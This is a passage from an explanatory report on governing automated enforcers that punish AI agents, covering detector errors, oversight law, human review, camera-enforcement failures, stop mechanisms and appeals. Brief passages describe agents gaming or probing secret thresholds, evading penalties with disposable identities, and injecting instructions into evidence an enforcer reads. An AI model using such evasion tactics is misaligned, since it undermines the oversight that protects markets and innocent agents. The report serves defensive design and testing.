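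The result is less clear than it looks, because the detector and the final score used the same measures. The notices advised firms to diversify across products, which lowers both the detector's reading and the final score. A firm could follow that advice and still keep prices high by producing little. The governed firms also got a status update every round, while the written ban never changed, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the feedback.

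The experiment doesn't measure false punishment either, because it had no group of firms known to be competing honestly. At least one sanction occurred in 81 of the 90 governed runs, but a firm may specialise only because it makes one product more cheaply. The paper's condition for deterrence is the earlier formula with the error rate q set to zero. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that two firms are a narrow test and that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

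The notices were weaker than the log. One firm learned from its notice that it was losing 100% of its profits, had paid 3,028.20 dollars in total and would get relief after two clean rounds. The notice listed the kinds of conduct the engine monitored but did not identify which had triggered the fine, and it omitted the measured value, the threshold and any way to object. It also disclosed the other firm's status, which in a real market would let competitors learn of a penalty before anyone had corrected a mistake in it.

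### Whether published rules help evaders

An operator that knows the exact threshold can keep its agent just within it. If the limit is 20 withdrawals a minute, for example, the agent can make 20 every minute all day. An operator that knows how the detector works can hide prohibited conduct from it. Enforcers often give these risks as a reason for keeping their rules secret.

If a rule sets the real limit of acceptable conduct, an agent that stays just below that limit is complying. If making 20 withdrawals a minute all day is harmful, the exchange has set the wrong limit and should add an hourly one. An operator also can't program its agent to follow a rule the operator doesn't know.

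The objection is stronger for detectors, which often measure a sign of wrongdoing instead of the wrongdoing itself. Market concentration, for example, is only a sign of collusion. An exchange can publish the ban on collusion and the penalties, but keep confidential which patterns start an investigation and when it makes random checks. Once it decides to punish, it has to show the operator evidence of the breach. An alarm from a secret detector, on its own, justifies containment at most. Reviewers and auditors need access to the detector in any case, because they can't otherwise check it.

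Keeping a threshold secret also gives little protection against software. If the threshold is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, an agent can find it in ten trials by halving the range each time. Some of those trials will draw penalties, but an operator with disposable identities can escape most of their effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recommend searching for loopholes in advance and fixing them through visible changes to the manifest. Their experiment didn't test full openness, since the firms' instructions named the monitored conduct but gave no numerical thresholds.

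### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision under Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation, in terms an ordinary person can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data.

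Providing a complex formula doesn't meet the duty, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may, so a counterfactual like the one in the sample notice could be enough. If a language model gives a plausible reason that didn't determine its verdict, the explanation arguably fails the "actually applied" standard.

A company can't refuse an access request just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that people misuse for purposes other than protecting their data. If legislators adopt that change, an enforcer might try to use it to refuse a seller who wants evidence to dispute a penalty.

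Article 12 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, but not to explain them. Article 86 gives people who suffer a legal or similarly significant harm a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't apply to safety components in road traffic management, so a driver excluded by such a system would have to rely on other laws.

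The EU has postponed Article 12, among other duties, to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which the EU has also postponed, so people probably can't use it before then.

The Digital Services Act already applies, and it protects companies as well as people. Article 17 requires hosting services, including online marketplaces, to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content, payments or account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must include:

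- the restriction and its duration;
- the facts behind the decision;
- any use of automated means;
- the legal or contractual rule and why the content breaks it;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

A seller expelled for a deceptive advertisement would clearly be entitled to this information. It is less clear whether Alder would be, since its agent withdrew offers too quickly but wrote nothing improper in them. A good decision record already contains the information, so a marketplace can avoid the uncertainty by sending it with every penalty.

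## Keeping people in charge of the system

Even if a market sends a clear notice with every penalty, it can keep punishing the wrong agents if nobody has the time to check its decisions or the power to stop it. An operator needs control over single cases, so that a reviewer can approve or cancel a penalty, and over the whole system, so that someone can halt all penalties or refuse to let them start. A reviewer who sees one case at a time may not notice that forty penalties rely on the same outdated map, and a manager who watches daily totals won't notice that one seller was expelled by mistake.

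Most of the evidence on how well human oversight works comes from traffic cameras, which automate enforcement against people. The camera flags a driver, and a person must then confirm the flag.

### Three ways to review single cases

Reviewers can approve every penalty before it takes effect, check a random sample, or review penalties only after an alarm, such as a complaint or a sudden rise in flags from one sensor. The table compares these three approaches for a system that produces 12,000 flags a day, of which 600 (5%) are false. Each review takes two minutes.

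| Method | Cases reviewed per day | Reviewers needed | False flags that reviewers see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each penalty | 12,000 | 57 | 600 | Reviewers short of time approve out of habit |
| Random sample | 400 | 2 | About 20 | About 580 innocent agents still get a penalty |
| Review on alarm | Varies | Few | Only those behind an alarm | Errors that look normal continue |

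Only the first method can protect every innocent agent. The sample measures how often the system is wrong. If reviewers find 20 false flags in a sample of 400, the true share of false flags is probably between 3% and 8%. Reviewers must choose the sample at random, not from complaints. They should also include some agents that the system didn't flag, to estimate how many violations it misses.

Human approval suits cases where a person must decide first. For small, reversible penalties that a machine may impose by itself, reviewing a random sample and using alarms is usually enough.

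### How many reviewers it takes

At two minutes each, 12,000 flags take 400 hours to review. With each reviewer spending seven hours a day on cases, the operator needs about 57 reviewers on duty. If flags arrive every day and reviewers work five days a week, it has to employ about 80, before allowing for holidays and illness.

An operator that hires fewer people but still wants every flag reviewed has to shorten the reviews. With R reviewers and N flags a day, the time for each flag, in seconds, is

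$$t = \frac{7 \times 3600 \times R}{N}$$

| Reviewers on duty | Time per flag |
|---|---|
| 57 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 63 seconds |
| 20 | 42 seconds |
| 10 | 21 seconds |
| 5 | 10.5 seconds |

A reviewer can glance at a photograph in 21 seconds, but that isn't enough time to open a map, check when a rule came into force or compare two agents' logs. Even with reviews this short, the operator can report that a person approved every penalty.

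An operator that can't afford 57 reviewers should reduce the number of flags, for example by requiring stronger evidence before the system raises one. It should also let flags expire without a penalty if nobody reviews them by a deadline. Otherwise the queue grows and reviewers come under pressure to approve faster.

### Traffic cameras with a person behind them

New York's transport authority put cameras on buses to catch cars blocking bus lanes and stops. *AI Cameras Mistakenly Issued 3,800 Parking Tickets* (Alaniz, 2024) relays an NBC New York report that the system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, although a person reviewed each ticket. Nearly 900 of the vehicles were legally parked, and many of their owners received photographs that proved it. The other tickets apparently came from a route where full enforcement had not yet begun. The authority attributed the errors to cameras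 that were not programmed correctly for their routes. It cancelled the tickets and refunded those who had paid.

Reviewers could have spotted many of the legally parked cars from the photographs. The mistaken tickets on the other route were harder to catch, because a photograph of a car in a bus lane looks the same whether or not enforcement has started. A reviewer can catch that mistake only if the screen also shows the rule and its starting date.

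Officers in Athens rejected most of the AI camera flags they reviewed. According to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*, leaked figures for April and May 2026 show about 13,000 flags from a handful of cameras. Officers reviewed 5,500 and upheld 400. They had to reject 3,800 because the cameras had calculated average speeds, a method with no basis in Greek law. Of the other 1,700, they upheld about 24%. Those they rejected included nonexistent passengers, gear changes misclassified as phone use, and dark shirts that hid a seat belt.

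The Greek government's figures, reported by the state broadcaster ERT, are much more favourable. The authorities confirmed 2,453 fines between late March and late May. Drivers objected to 420, and the state accepted 52 of the objections, mostly because of medical emergencies. The 2,453 confirmed fines are hard to reconcile with 400 upheld flags over nearly the same period. The government's figures also don't show that the other fines were correct, since most drivers never objected.

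The newspaper Ta Nea reported that one driver faced a 350-euro fine and a month without his licence for not wearing a seat belt. He said that he had worn it and that two thirds of the photograph was too dark to show it. When 1,219 fines had been issued, 17 were under re-examination. Police sources told the paper that it was not rare for a second look at the video to contradict the first flag.

If the leaked figures are right, the officers in Athens prevented many false punishments but left 7,500 flags unreviewed. Reviewing all 13,000 flags at two minutes each would have taken about 433 hours, or one or two people's work over those two months. The officers may have had other duties, or the cases may have taken much longer than two minutes. Either way, there were too few reviewers even in a small pilot.

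In Australia, the evidence is mostly complaints. Avinash Singh, a traffic lawyer, told the motoring site WhichCar that cameras had mistaken wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. Transport authorities say that trained people review the images before anyone gets a penalty. Singh defends drivers for a living and gave no error rate, so his examples show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often. He also complained that drivers cannot check how thorough the review is, a fair criticism of all these systems.

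### When reviewers defer to the machine

Even reviewers with enough time may accept a flag because a machine produced it, a tendency known as automation bias. The work encourages this. If 95% of flags are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time. Rejecting a flag also often takes more effort than approving it, especially if the reviewer has to justify a rejection in writing but can approve with one click.

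An operator can measure how much reviewers defer to the machine by giving two groups of them the same 200 false flags. One group sees the machine's verdict and the evidence, and the other sees only the evidence. If the first group rejects 120 flags and the second rejects 170, showing the verdict lowers the share of false flags that reviewers catch from 85% to 60%.

Hiding the system's verdict from reviewers doesn't help if they know that every case they see was flagged. The operator therefore has to mix in cases that the system did not flag. Reviewing these cases takes extra time, but it also reveals violations that the system missed.

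In ordinary work, reviewers can record their own finding before they see the automated enforcer's. When the enforcer is a language model, they should see the evidence before they read the model's written reasons. The operator should ask reviewers for a short reason for approvals as well as rejections, and should not pay them per case.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A planted case is one whose correct answer the operator already knows. The operator puts it into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewer, and the software removes it after the decision so that nobody receives a penalty.

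Suppose reviewers reject 120 of 200 planted false flags. They miss 80, so about 40% of false flags pass the human check. With 200 cases, the true figure probably lies between 33% and 47%. In the system with 600 false flags a day, about 240 innocent agents would still receive a penalty daily.

Even with a good detector, reviewers may approve too many false flags. In the earlier example of a market with 10,000 agents, a detector flagged 90 violators and 99 innocent agents. If reviewers approve all 90 correct flags and 40% of the false ones, they punish about 40 innocent agents, and the probability that a punished agent is guilty rises from 48% to 69%. To raise it to 90%, they would have to reject about 90% of the false flags, approving no more than 10 of the 99.

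The operator also needs to plant cases in which the agent did break the rule, because a reviewer who rejects every flag would get a perfect score on a test that contained only false flags.

Planted cases should cover different kinds of mistake, and the operator should report the catch rate for each kind separately. Reviewers might catch 95% of the flags for an empty seat but only 10% of the flags that come from a wrong map, and an average would hide the 10%. Penalties that a reviewer later cancelled are a good source of planted cases, because they contain errors that got past the system at least once. Invented cases are more likely to look unusual, and reviewers may learn to recognise them.

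The same method shows how much time a review needs. In an invented example, reviewers catch 90% of planted false flags in two minutes, 80% in one minute and 45% in 20 seconds. The operator can then see how many more false flags reviewers would miss if it cut staff and left less time for each review. Each operator has to measure its own figures, and publishing them would answer Singh's complaint.

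### Four stages before launch

Planted cases test the reviewers, but the operator must also test the enforcer before it can do damage. The operator can do this in four stages.

When the enforcer runs without penalties, it makes its decisions as usual, but nothing happens to the agents. Investigators check flagged and unflagged cases to estimate both kinds of error. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000 agents that kept the rule and find no false flags. At ten minutes per agent, that takes about 500 hours.

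It is hard to judge a system's accuracy from the number of flags alone. UNIAN's *Камери зі ШІ виявили тисячі порушників на дорогах*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a trial in the English West Midlands. In two weeks, cameras at two sites flagged about 19,000 possible cases of drivers using phones or people not wearing seat belts. Nobody was fined, and operators checked the system's accuracy on 8,024 images. The report omits how many of those the operators confirmed, which is the figure that matters for a launch.

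Agents have no reason to change their behaviour before launch. After launch, penalties will make violations rarer, so the share of flags that are false will probably rise.

During a warning period, operators receive notices but no penalties. They can fix faults such as a badly set withdrawal limit, and some will point out errors that the investigators missed. But they have little reason to dispute a warning that carries no penalty, so a low number of objections is weak evidence that the flags are right.

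A trial also shows how much work reviewers will have. Western Australia's cameras logged about 380,000 offences before fines began, according to a headline on WhichCar. Reviewing that many at two minutes each would take about 12,700 hours, or a year's work for eight people.

In tests with hostile agents, testers try to get innocent agents punished and guilty ones cleared. They file false reports, coordinate accusations, change identity after a penalty and hide instructions to the enforcer in the evidence it reads. They should use several kinds of attacker, because the best way to handle reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations depended on what the bad agents were trying to do. They should also try to trigger the emergency stop, because an agent that can shut down the enforcer at will can break any rule unpunished.

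In a small launch, the operator penalises only a few agents and keeps the maximum penalties low. If it starts with 5% of agents in the example, it gets about 600 flags a day, which three reviewers can handle. Choosing these agents at random lets the operator compare them with the other 95% to see whether penalties change behaviour. It should expand the launch only after the measured error rates have stayed within set limits for several weeks, and return to an earlier stage if they rise.

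The camera cases in New York and Athens suggest two further checks. The software should store the enforcement stage for each place and rule, and block penalties where enforcement hasn't started. Someone should also confirm that each rule has a legal or contractual basis before the system starts flagging violations. That check would have spared officers in Athens from reviewing 3,800 of their 5,500 cases.

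### How England stopped its motorway cameras

A system can pass its tests and fail later, so someone must be able to stop it. The clearest case is HADECS3X, a type of speed camera used on roads with variable speed limits by National Highways, the public company that runs England's motorways and major A roads. One system set the limits on electronic signs and another operated the cameras. Lightwood, the roads minister at the time, told Parliament in the statement *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that there was sometimes a slight delay between the two systems.

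Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* puts the delay at about 17.33 seconds. If a limit changed and changed back within that time, the camera could apply a limit that drivers no longer saw. A driver passing a "60" sign at 55 miles an hour might then appear to break a limit of 40. The camera could also miss a driver exceeding a limit that had just dropped.

National Highways counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras. Not all of the wrong activations led to a penalty.

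| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | National Highways begins to upgrade the cameras |
| 25 January 2025 | Police tell National Highways about a possible problem with an offence on the M5 motorway |
| 10 September 2025 | National Highways informs the Department for Transport |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the problem is national |
| 17 October 2025 | The camera supplier, on National Highways' instructions, stops sending the data to the police |
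| 16 December 2025 | The government publishes its statement to Parliament and promises to refund fines and remove penalty points |
| 17 November 2026 | The government announces that the Home Office has withdrawn the cameras' approval |

The pause came four days after ministers knew the extent of the problem, but 265 days after the first police alert. At the average rate of just under two errors a day, the cameras would have produced about 480 more wrong activations in those 265 days. Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026) summarises an independent review by Tracy Westall, which found that the fault came to light through a member of the public's dashcam footage and might otherwise have stayed hidden.

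The speed cameras' errors were so rare that ordinary review was unlikely to find them. About one activation in 2,260 was wrong, so a random sample of 400 a day would have included one roughly every six days, and the reviewer would still have had to notice that the limit was wrong. The Home Office's requirement that automatic cameras have a second, independent method of measuring speed couldn't help, because the cameras had measured speed correctly but compared it with the wrong limit. Reviewers could have found the fault sooner by checking all flags raised within half a minute of a change to the sign. A system that punishes agents should likewise sample more heavily after a change to a rule, a map or software.

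The sharply critical blog post *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes the review's list of what went wrong after the first alert, including little use of data, wrong assumptions about the cause and scale, and a lack of ownership. The police relied on National Highways for accurate data, and National Highways relied on a supplier to run the cameras, so the police could not easily tell one bad case from a faulty system.

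Finding the fault late also made the stop more disruptive. The National Police Chiefs' Council told the forces involved to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. This cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, far more than the number of known errors. If an enforcer records the exact rule, software version and recent changes for each decision, it can search for the affected cases and cancel only those.

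The government kept the problem from the public for two months after the pause. Lightwood said ministers did not want to undermine confidence in enforcement or affect how people drove before a solution was ready. That concern is serious on a motorway, where drivers may speed if they know the cameras are off. But people who had been wrongly fined lost two months when they could have challenged their penalties. An operator with a substitute ready, such as patrols or human checks, has less reason to keep a pause secret.

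### Withdrawing the cameras' approval

The pause was temporary, and the Home Office had agreed a technical solution by December 2025, but the solution was still not in place the following October, according to *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026). Further tests then revealed a second possible fault from the same upgrade. According to *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (Primary Ignition, 2026), National Highways put the probability of the circumstances behind this fault at no more than 0.1% and had no evidence that it had affected anyone. The Home Office still withdrew approval, and National Highways ended the supplier's contract to use the cameras for enforcement.

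Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* reported that the decision in effect deactivated 154 of 400 cameras of this type and left the rest in use. Ames believes the fault affected every HADECS3X camera on the network.

The roads minister who announced the decision said that ministers would not accept even a "hypothetical risk" of incorrect prosecutions, a standard that no enforcement system, human or automatic, could meet. A better reason for the decision was that one upgrade had caused two faults, and the first was still not fixed after a year. This suggests that nobody had tested the upgrade well enough to trust the rest of it.

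### Approval for an enforcer that changes

Type approval means that an authority tests a device model and then accepts evidence from every device of that model. In Britain, a court can accept a record from an approved automatic camera without further evidence. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) sets out the conditions. An independent laboratory tests production models at the manufacturer's expense. A camera may show a blank screen, but it fails if it displays a reading outside the permitted error, or any reading when no measurement should be possible. A person must verify each record before it leaves the viewing system, and can take extenuating circumstances into account.

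Markets, road authorities and robot fleet operators could approve enforcers in a similar way. The permission to show a blank screen is especially useful to copy because it is equivalent to a finding of "not proven".

The first difficulty is deciding what the approval covers. The Home Office includes the measuring equipment, anything electrically connected to it, and the software that processes violations. Despite this broad definition, the HADECS3X fault arose in the timing between the cameras and the system that set the signs. An approval for an enforcer should therefore name every system that supplies it with data, including maps, clocks and the register of rules. Testers should change the data in one system while the others are running and check what the enforcer does before the change reaches them.

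A second difficulty is that software changes after approval. If the enforcer is built on a language model, a new model version, a reworded instruction or a different threshold can change who gets punished. Approval should apply only to one exact version, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint. After any change, the operator would run the new version on a large set of past cases with known answers and compare the results with the old version's. Each test should include some new cases, because developers may otherwise tune the system to pass. If an outside company hosts the model, the operator also needs a contract that prevents the company from replacing it without notice.

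The Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) announced that Britain would add a United Nations regulation on software updates to its vehicle approval scheme, with the first mandatory date for new vehicle types in June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a process for determining whether an update affects any approved system. The operator of an enforcer could follow the same procedure, but it should treat a change as relevant until tests show otherwise.

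An enforcer that keeps learning while in service is harder to approve, because the version that punishes an agent in March may differ from the one that passed the test in January. The simplest solution is to stop it from learning while it enforces. A copy can learn from new cases, and the operator can replace the approved version with the copy once it passes the same test.

If learning has to continue, the approval must set limits that the learned part can't change. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) describes a similar approach in the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, machine-learning components that change their own behaviour and perform safety functions will need an independent assessment, and machinery containing them must stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves. A separate fixed program could cap the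 size and daily number of an enforcer's penalties, and block any penalty that lacks a minimum set of evidence. These limits reduce the damage a bad change can do, but an enforcer can stay within them and still start punishing the wrong agents.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A provider could probably describe in advance how a threshold will adjust to new data, but not how a neural network will evaluate merging maneuvers next year.

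### Who can stop the system, and when

The person on duty should be able to pause penalties at once, without asking anyone who would lose money or reputation from the pause. Restarting them should require the agreement of someone outside the team that runs the enforcer, because a mistaken restart can punish hundreds of innocent agents, whereas an unnecessary pause usually means a few hours of missed violations.

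An outside body should also be able to withdraw approval, as the Home Office did, because an operator may be slow to admit that its own system is failing. Violators would use this power to escape penalties, so the punished agents should not have it, but they need a fast way to send evidence to someone who does.

Deciding the triggers in advance makes it harder to explain away bad figures. The values in this table are suggestions for the example with 12,000 flags a day.

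| Measured value | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong penalties in the daily sample of 400 | 10 or more | Pause penalties under the rules concerned |
| Planted false flags that reviewers approve | More than 10% in a month | Stop penalties that depend on human approval |
| Penalties from one sensor or under one rule | Twice the usual daily number | Pause that sensor or rule until someone has checked it |
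| Age of the oldest unreviewed flag | More than three days | Let the flag expire and reduce the number of new ones |
| A proven error that could affect other cases | One | Pause every enforcer with the same software and search the records |
| A change to the approved version without new tests | One | Return to the last approved version |

The first trigger is set high enough that chance alone rarely sets it off. If 1% of penalties are wrong, a daily sample of 400 contains four wrong ones on average, and ten or more on only about one day in 125. If the error rate rises to 5%, the average rises to 20, and the first day's sample has a better than 99% chance of containing at least ten.

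Sampling would have been too slow to catch an error as rare as the one in the HADECS3X cameras, which is why a single proven error can be enough. Not every error should have this effect, though. A reviewer who overlooks a line in a log gets one case wrong, while a wrong clock probably affects every case that used it.

A pause should cover penalties and leave safety functions running. On England's motorways, signs continued to display speed limits during the pause, and National Highways added patrols. A warehouse that pauses fines for robots entering a closed zone should keep the barrier that stops them. The enforcer can also continue to record violations, and people can decide the serious ones.

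The operator should practise stopping automated penalties before launch and at regular intervals afterwards. A drill shows how long penalties continue after the decision to stop them, and whether those already under way stop too. For example, a suspension scheduled for the next day may still take effect unless someone cancels it.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must fit the risks, the system's degree of autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

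- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt safely.

For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 26 also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend its use if the organisation has reason to believe that using the system as instructed poses a serious risk. The EU has postponed Article 14 and the other duties for high-risk uses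 until December 2027.

Article 14 covers both single cases and the whole system, but it sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation that gives reviewers ten seconds per flag could point to its "reject" button and claim to comply. A regulator could reply that nobody can interpret the output correctly in ten seconds. Reviewers' results on planted test cases would help settle the dispute.

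Guidance for public bodies has the same gap. Karanicolas (2024) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* for an agency that advises the United States government on administrative procedure. He argues that merely inserting a "human in the loop" is unsatisfactory, because human review isn't always meaningful. He also criticises existing rules for lacking clear performance standards, and recommends that agencies plan for failing systems and be willing to retire them.

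One model he discusses is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, whose obligations increase with a system's likely impact. At the two highest impact levels, a human must make the final decision. As New York's parking tickets showed, that rule protects people only if the human has the time and information to disagree with the system.

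## Giving an appeal that can undo the punishment

People who review a penalty before it takes effect see only what the enforcer recorded. The owner of the car with the loose antenna knows something that isn't in any record, and can say so in an appeal. But an appeal is worth little unless it can cancel the penalty and repair the damage already done.

Apart from a few blockchains, the working examples of appeals that can undo a punishment all involve people or companies challenging a platform or a government, not agents that punish each other.

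### Who may appeal

An agent can file an appeal within a second and attach its logs, but it may lack information that its operator has, such as that a technician knocked its antenna loose. It also can't agree to a settlement. The operator therefore needs its own right to appeal, and the power to withdraw an appeal that its agent filed by mistake.

Penalties also hurt outsiders. When a market suspends a purchasing agent, suppliers may lose orders they have already started to fill. These suppliers should be able to ask for those orders to go ahead even if the agent's operator accepts the suspension.

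Letting outsiders appeal a decision not to punish someone is riskier. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets social media users challenge a platform's decision to leave up a post they reported. In a market, rivals like those in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations could use the same right to repeat a false accusation, so the market could limit that right to operators that can show a loss of their own.

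Johnson's design for a shared knowledge base lets only high-reputation agents dispute an entry. A market shouldn't apply that rule to penalties, because a wrong penalty lowers the reputation the agent needs to contest it.

### Whether the penalty waits for the decision

Suppose a trading agent earns its operator 200 an hour. A 24-hour suspension costs the operator 4,800, and customers who found another supplier that day may not come back. If the appeal takes two weeks to review, winning it changes little except the agent's record.

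The enforcer can avoid this by postponing the penalty until the reviewer has decided. Let p be the probability that the agent is guilty, L the daily loss to an innocent agent under the penalty, and H the daily harm that a guilty agent does while the penalty waits. Postponing is better when

$$(1-p)\,L > p\,H$$

With p = 0.85, L = 4,800 and H = 500, an immediate penalty has an expected cost of 720 a day and a postponed one 425, so it is better to postpone the penalty. If the enforcer can block the harmful action, as the exchange does in the sample notice, H is close to zero and postponing is almost always better. A vehicle that broadcasts false positions could cause a crash, so other vehicles should ignore its messages at once. The review then has to be fast.

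If every appeal postpones the penalty, guilty operators will appeal just to gain time. Charging interest on postponed fines removes part of that advantage, and quick decisions remove most of the rest. A reviewer needs only minutes for a simple case, such as counting 31 signed messages. For harder cases, a market could require a person to decide within two hours whether the penalty should wait, and to give a final decision within a few days. If the reviewer misses a deadline, the penalty should lapse.

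Some blockchains build in the delay. Polkadot holds every slash for 27 days so that a vote can reverse it. On Symbiotic, a restaking system, a service can choose to give a "resolver" a fixed period to veto each slashing request. The deposit has to stay locked during that period so that the offender can't withdraw it. If the resolver does nothing, the slash can go ahead, so an inattentive resolver gives operators no protection.

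Some laws require notice instead. A Seattle law applies when companies "deactivate" app-based workers, such as couriers, by blocking their accounts. In its *Seattle deactivations notice of rights*, Uber promises 14 days' notice, except for egregious misconduct, which includes endangering someone's physical safety. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation normally requires online marketplaces to give business sellers 30 days' notice before closing their accounts. It covers only marketplaces that serve consumers, so it would not help firms whose agents trade with each other. The European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025.

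### Who must prove what

The enforcer holds the record, so it should have to prove the breach. Seattle's law, whose text appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), requires a company to investigate fairly before it deactivates a worker. For egregious misconduct, the company may deactivate the worker first, but it must normally finish investigating within 14 days. It must show that the violation more likely than not occurred, apply its rules consistently and keep the penalty proportionate. It also can't deactivate anyone solely because of a score calculated from customer ratings.

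Under the earlier threshold formula, a "more likely than not" standard is appropriate only if a wrongful deactivation is no worse than a missed violation. If a market's operators consider a wrongful deactivation much worse, they should require stronger proof both in the first decision and on appeal.

Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart challenged two of the law's requirements: that companies give workers a written deactivation policy, and that the policy be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block these requirements while the case continues, though one of the three judges partly dissented. The companies asked the court to reconsider, and the city opposed that request in June, according to *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (Morse, 2026).

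A rule about proof also needs a consequence for an enforcer that produces no evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is one of several independent bodies that the DSA allows to review platforms' decisions outside court. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) reports that it did so in 7,378 of 10,285 decisions, or 72%. More than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts were within its remit, but platforms supplied enough material for it to review fewer than 150. Some platforms said they could not find the content.

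The centre's decisions aren't binding, so a user can win by default and still not get their account back. A market can set a stronger rule, under which a penalty lapses if the enforcer doesn't hand over the decision record within 24 hours.

### Who decides

A model that reviews appeals against its own punishments is likely to repeat its errors. Suppose an enforcer built on a language model has wrongly punished 100 agents. In 80 cases it misread a type of log that it always misreads, and the other 20 errors were random. If the same model reviews the appeals, it will uphold all 80 punishments based on the misread logs and, if it errs on 10% of the rest, about 2 more. A reviewer that also errs 10% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would uphold only about 10 of the 100 punishments.

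Johnson's design gives each dispute to a panel that excludes the original reviewers, but it doesn't require panels to include different models. Even models from different companies may share mistakes. An operator can test a proposed reviewer on old cases that the enforcer is known to have got wrong and count how many of those errors the reviewer repeats. The DSA does not let platforms decide internal complaints by automated means alone.

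In Seattle, the company that imposed the penalty hears the first challenge. Uber's *Seattle deactivation challenge procedure policy* says a team member reviews the case, including any new photographs or documents, and replies within 14 days. Drivers who carry passengers had a more independent option under an earlier law from 2021, which *Deactivation with and without Representation* describes as the first in the United States to let such drivers challenge a deactivation through arbitration.

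How outside reviewers are funded can affect their decisions. Under the DSA, the platforms pay for out-of-court proceedings. A body that earns a fee for each case has a reason to favour users so that more of them bring cases, and one that depends on a single company has a reason to favour that company. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. A market could avoid both incentives by having all operators pay into a common fund and assigning reviewers at random.

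Kleros, an arbitration service on a blockchain, draws jurors at random from people who have locked up tokens, with better odds for larger stakes. Jurors earn fees for voting with the majority and lose tokens for voting against it. Each appeal goes to a jury with twice as many seats plus one, so 3 jurors become 7 and then 15. If each juror is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 78%, 87% and 95% of cases. Larger juries help much less if everyone relies on the same misleading log. The payments also reward jurors for predicting how others will vote, which may differ from what the evidence supports.

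### What a successful appeal restores

Because lifting a suspension doesn't bring back missed orders, the reviewer should be able to order other remedies as well:

- repayment of the fine or deposit, with interest;
- the agent's old reputation score and place in any queue;
- compensation for lost business, for example at the agent's average hourly earnings over the previous month;
- removal of the finding from the count of earlier breaches;
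- a correction to everyone who received news of the penalty.

In Seattle, a worker whose deactivation was unjustified is entitled to reinstatement and back pay, according to Fair Work Center's *Deactivation resources*. The worker may have to sue to get them. Until June 2027, the city can investigate only whether a company followed the procedure for deactivating a worker, not whether it had a good reason to do so, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*.

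In Australia, a national law lets platform workers challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, an independent tribunal. They must generally have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months, and they have 21 days to apply. The commission can order the platform to reactivate the account and make up lost pay.

| Scheme | Time to appeal | Penalty during the appeal | Who decides | Time for a decision | What the winner gets |
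|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's internal complaints under the DSA | At least 6 months | Continues | The platform, not by software alone | No fixed limit | The content or account |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 6 months | Continues | An outside body | 65 days on average | A non-binding decision |
| Seattle's law | 90 days | Starts after 14 days' notice | The company, then a court | 14 days for the company | The account and back pay |
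| Australia's law | 21 days | Continues | A public tribunal | No fixed limit | The account and lost pay |
| Polkadot | 27 days | Waits | A governance vote | 27 days | The deposit, which stays untouched |

Only Polkadot's scheme delays the penalty to allow time for an appeal. Appeals under the other schemes would all be too slow to spare an agent a 24-hour suspension that starts immediately.

### How a wrongly revoked vehicle gets its certificates back

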